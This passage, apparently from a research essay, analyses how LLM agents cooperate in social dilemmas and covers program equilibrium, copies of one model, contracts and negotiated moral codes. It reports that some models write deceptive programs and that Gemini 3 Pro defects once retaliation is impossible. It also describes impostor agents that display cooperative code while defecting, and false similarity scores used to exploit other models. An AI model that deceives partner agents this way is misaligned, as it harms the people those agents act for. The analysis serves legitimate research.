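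### What a model's name reveals

In Affonso's tests, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time.

But others can't tell which rule an agent follows from its name alone. Owners add their own instructions, and in the experiment by Willis and colleagues the same models wrote both Collective and Selfish strategies. An agent's record can also mislead. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth and last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

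The cooperative models do not behave like universalising agents either. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. These figures are rough because the frontier models played only one trial per condition, against fixed programs. Still, a selfish partner who recognised such a model would have a reason to cooperate with it in a repeated game. Recognising a model in this way is a different kind of observability from the one that helps universalisers.

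### Program equilibrium

An agent could learn more about its partner from source code than from a name. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which players submit programs that can read each other before they act. A pair of programs is in program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two players who both submit the program "If my partner's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect" get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program meets a defector and gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch. The players cooperate in a single encounter, without a shared history or concern for each other.

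Matching the text exactly is fragile. If a developer changes a single character in one copy, both copies defect and earn 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can find such proofs even if different people wrote the two programs.

| Program | Earns from its own kind | Earns from a defector | Earns from an unconditional cooperator | That cooperator earns |
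|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Like Curry and Roemer's Kantians, both programs would take over a population of defectors. But they defect against each other, so if two developers each ship a cooperative agent, the two agents may not cooperate with each other.

Both programs also work only if the displayed code is the code that runs. Suppose an impostor displays the identical-code program but always defects, and a check exposes it with probability v. It earns 5 − 4v on average from a real user, while real users earn 3 from each other. The check deters impostors only if it catches them more than half the time.

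Language models are harder to verify than short programs because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on instructions that an owner may keep private. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, which replaces proof with judgment. That judgment can fail, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models that wrote programs for each other to read produced deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones.

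### Copies of one model

If half of all agents run the same model, random matching gives every agent an even chance of meeting one that runs it, including agents that don't run it themselves. The model's popularity alone therefore creates no assortment.

Assortment arises if copies of the same model cluster. Suppose that two trading platforms have equally many agents, and that a moral model runs 80 per cent of the agents on one platform and 20 per cent on the other. If agents deal only within their platform, a moral agent meets another moral agent 68 per cent of the time, and a selfish agent meets a moral agent 32 per cent of the time. The difference gives a σ of 0.36, which is above the 0.28 at which universalising-or-selfish agents take over in the random games. However, this result requires owners to compare earnings across both platforms. If they look only at their own platform, each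 platform is a separate population with random matching, and the advantage disappears.

Copies can also cooperate because they expect to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the models weren't told how similar they were to their partner, all but the oldest defected essentially every time. When they were told, as a percentage, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity.

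Kundu and colleagues explain this with an agent that expects its partner to make the same change of strategy with probability b. They know of no earlier study of such an agent, but in two-player games it values its options the same way as Alger and Weibull's homo moralis, with b in place of κ. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy once b exceeds one half.

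The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, so they cooperated as selfish agents that expect the other agent to make the same choice. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high similarity scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. An agent that could display a false score would get such models to cooperate and could then defect against them.

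### Where selfish models settle

Joint work between AI agents can be a stag hunt. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents on a joint task each choose whether to work locally or send a query, which lowers the sender's payoff by 0.10. Both get 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Querying is better only if the partner queries more than 90 per cent of the time, so cautious agents will both work locally. If its partners recognised it, a universalising agent would gain 0.20 by entering a population that had settled on working locally, but it would gain nothing if selfish agents already queried together.

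In other tasks, agents do better by acting differently from each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents screen the same applicants by reading either CVs or cover letters. When the agents read different kinds of document, 73 per cent of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69 per cent when they read the same kind and so make the same mistakes.

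Ballestero and colleagues tested both skills with questions such as "Name a city". When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When different answers earned a reward, the copies agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Pairs of different models agreed less often in both tasks. Asking a model to list many answers and pick one at random helped it to give a different answer from its partner.

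These questions had no safer answer, so they don't show whether models would take the risk of hunting stag. Affonso reports coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent, but those rates average stag hunts together with quite different games. The evidence on whether models can choose differently from each other applies more directly. If they chose independently, two copies of the Granite model that dared in 96 per cent of rounds would both dare about 92 per cent of the time. Two copies of the 3B version would both swerve every time. Neither pair would settle into hawk and dove roles.

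Suppose that selfish agents are all copies of one model, and that they always reach the better outcome in coordination games but always take the same action as each other in anti-coordination games, with either action equally likely. Their average payoff in anti-coordination games is then −0.33, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium. With visible types and random matching, the share of universalising agents would be 37.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when selfish pairs coordinate equally well but play the mixed equilibrium in anti-coordination games. This is an extreme case, but it shows that similarity among selfish models can help a moral rule by making them worse at choosing different actions.

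The advantage could disappear if a small software update let selfish pairs divide roles by a shared coin toss. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) describes a protocol for this, in which each agent tosses a coin and the two combine their results. But if universalisers used the protocol with each other while selfish pairs still played every equilibrium equally often, the universalising share would rise from 25 to 57 per cent, because universalisers would no longer clash in hawk-dove games.

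### What follows for a designer

A developer could expect a fixed universalising rule to keep some of the market only if partners could verify the rule, owners judged agents by their average earnings, selfish agents often failed to coordinate, and prisoner's dilemmas were uncommon.

Pushing the share of agents that follow the rule above its stable level lets selfish agents gain at the others' expense. Suppose a large developer made 60 per cent of all agents universalise. In the random games, owners of universalising agents would earn 33 per encounter and owners of selfish agents would earn 41. Both groups would earn more than the 28 they would get in an all-selfish market, but each owner of a universalising agent would do better by switching to a selfish one. The developer could hold the share at 60 per cent only if owners couldn't switch or had other reasons to keep their agents.

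A conditional rule avoids most of this subsidy, but the choice of condition affects other moral agents. The identical-code program defects against an unconditional cooperator, earning 5 and leaving it with 0. The universalising-or-selfish rule also defects against unconditional cooperators in prisoner's dilemmas. A developer who adopted either rule would exploit the customers of a competitor whose agents cooperate unconditionally.

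FairBot doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators, but this leaves it less secure against defectors. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as FairBots, so they can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half of the population, a defector earns more than 3 on average and can spread. Exploiting unconditional cooperators prevents this by keeping them rare. A designer who wants to protect them needs another way to keep defectors out.

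Developers can also choose whether to write a rule down or let an agent learn one. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) recommends combining the two. It notes that explicit rules are easier to oversee but hard to define for every situation, and that they may contradict one another. Learned morality adapts better, but agents that learn in social dilemmas may settle on inefficient norms. The model adds a reason to keep at least part of the rule explicit, because a universalising agent gains from selfish partners only when those partners can predict what it will do.

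### Contracts and institutions instead of moral agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for changing the rules of the interaction instead of the agents. They reason that moral training or prompting works only if developers and users choose to apply it, and that competition may put those who do at a disadvantage. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, and the modern ones defected throughout without an added mechanism. They then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, a mediator or a contract.

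A very simple contract can make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish agent. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns 0. If they agree that a lone defector pays its partner 2.5, both earn 2.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. It earns 3 instead of 2.5 if the partner cooperates, and 2.5 instead of 1 if the partner defects.

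A mediator acts for any player who delegates to it. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. Delegating never earns less than playing alone. (This mediator would also exploit an unconditional cooperator who didn't delegate.)

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation in these tests. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. When Tewolde and colleagues applied the replicator equation to the models' payoffs, selection increased cooperation under the mechanisms. These results are strong evidence that selfish models can cooperate under suitable institutions. A designer who can provide a contract probably shouldn't rely on an agent's morals.

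But someone has to enforce the payment or run the mediator, and a contract covers only the actions its drafters anticipated. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round, which illustrates what may happen where enforcement stops.

Institutions also change the mix of games that agents play. The contract above turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where both players want to cooperate. If contracts did this for every prisoner's dilemma in the random games, the share of universalisers would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. A mediator that also helped selfish pairs coordinate in stag hunts and divide roles would make the population better off with no need for the moral rule, but it would lower the share of universalisers by removing the failures that let them enter the population.

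### Negotiated moral codes

*Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024) proposes something between a contract and a moral rule. Agents with different goals would negotiate a shared moral code that limits what each may do to pursue its goals. An agent that wants profit and one that wants to protect wildlife could follow the same code and still act differently. In the model, by contrast, a moral rule determines the agent's choice in every game.

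Agents would declare which code they follow, and others would check their actions against it. They could punish violators or refuse to deal with them, and could bargain over changes to the code. They would also universalise, asking what would happen if everyone were allowed to take a certain kind of action, because a rule that benefits everyone is easier to agree on. Hutchins rejects the idea that agents will cooperate simply because they all reason alike, calling it too brittle when free riders exist.

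The proposal addresses the universalising rule's main weakness, because a code that obliges its followers to punish violators doesn't benefit defectors. It still requires agents to be able to see violations, and to punish them even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Bargaining may also favour the strong. Hutchins expects a code that gives each agent as much freedom as is compatible with others' freedom, but an agent that others can't punish has little reason to accept such a code.

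Hutchins proposes to test codes in simulation by giving each group of agents a code written in a formal language. The agents would learn to maximise their own success under that code, including by exploiting its gaps, while the codes evolved according to how well each group did. The model of moral and selfish agents leaves out this selection between groups, which could spread a code even if following it put individual agents at a disadvantage. Hutchins expects fragmentation into rival groups to be perhaps the most important way cooperation fails. An agent working for one company may follow its group's code perfectly and still treat every outsider as a selfish agent would.
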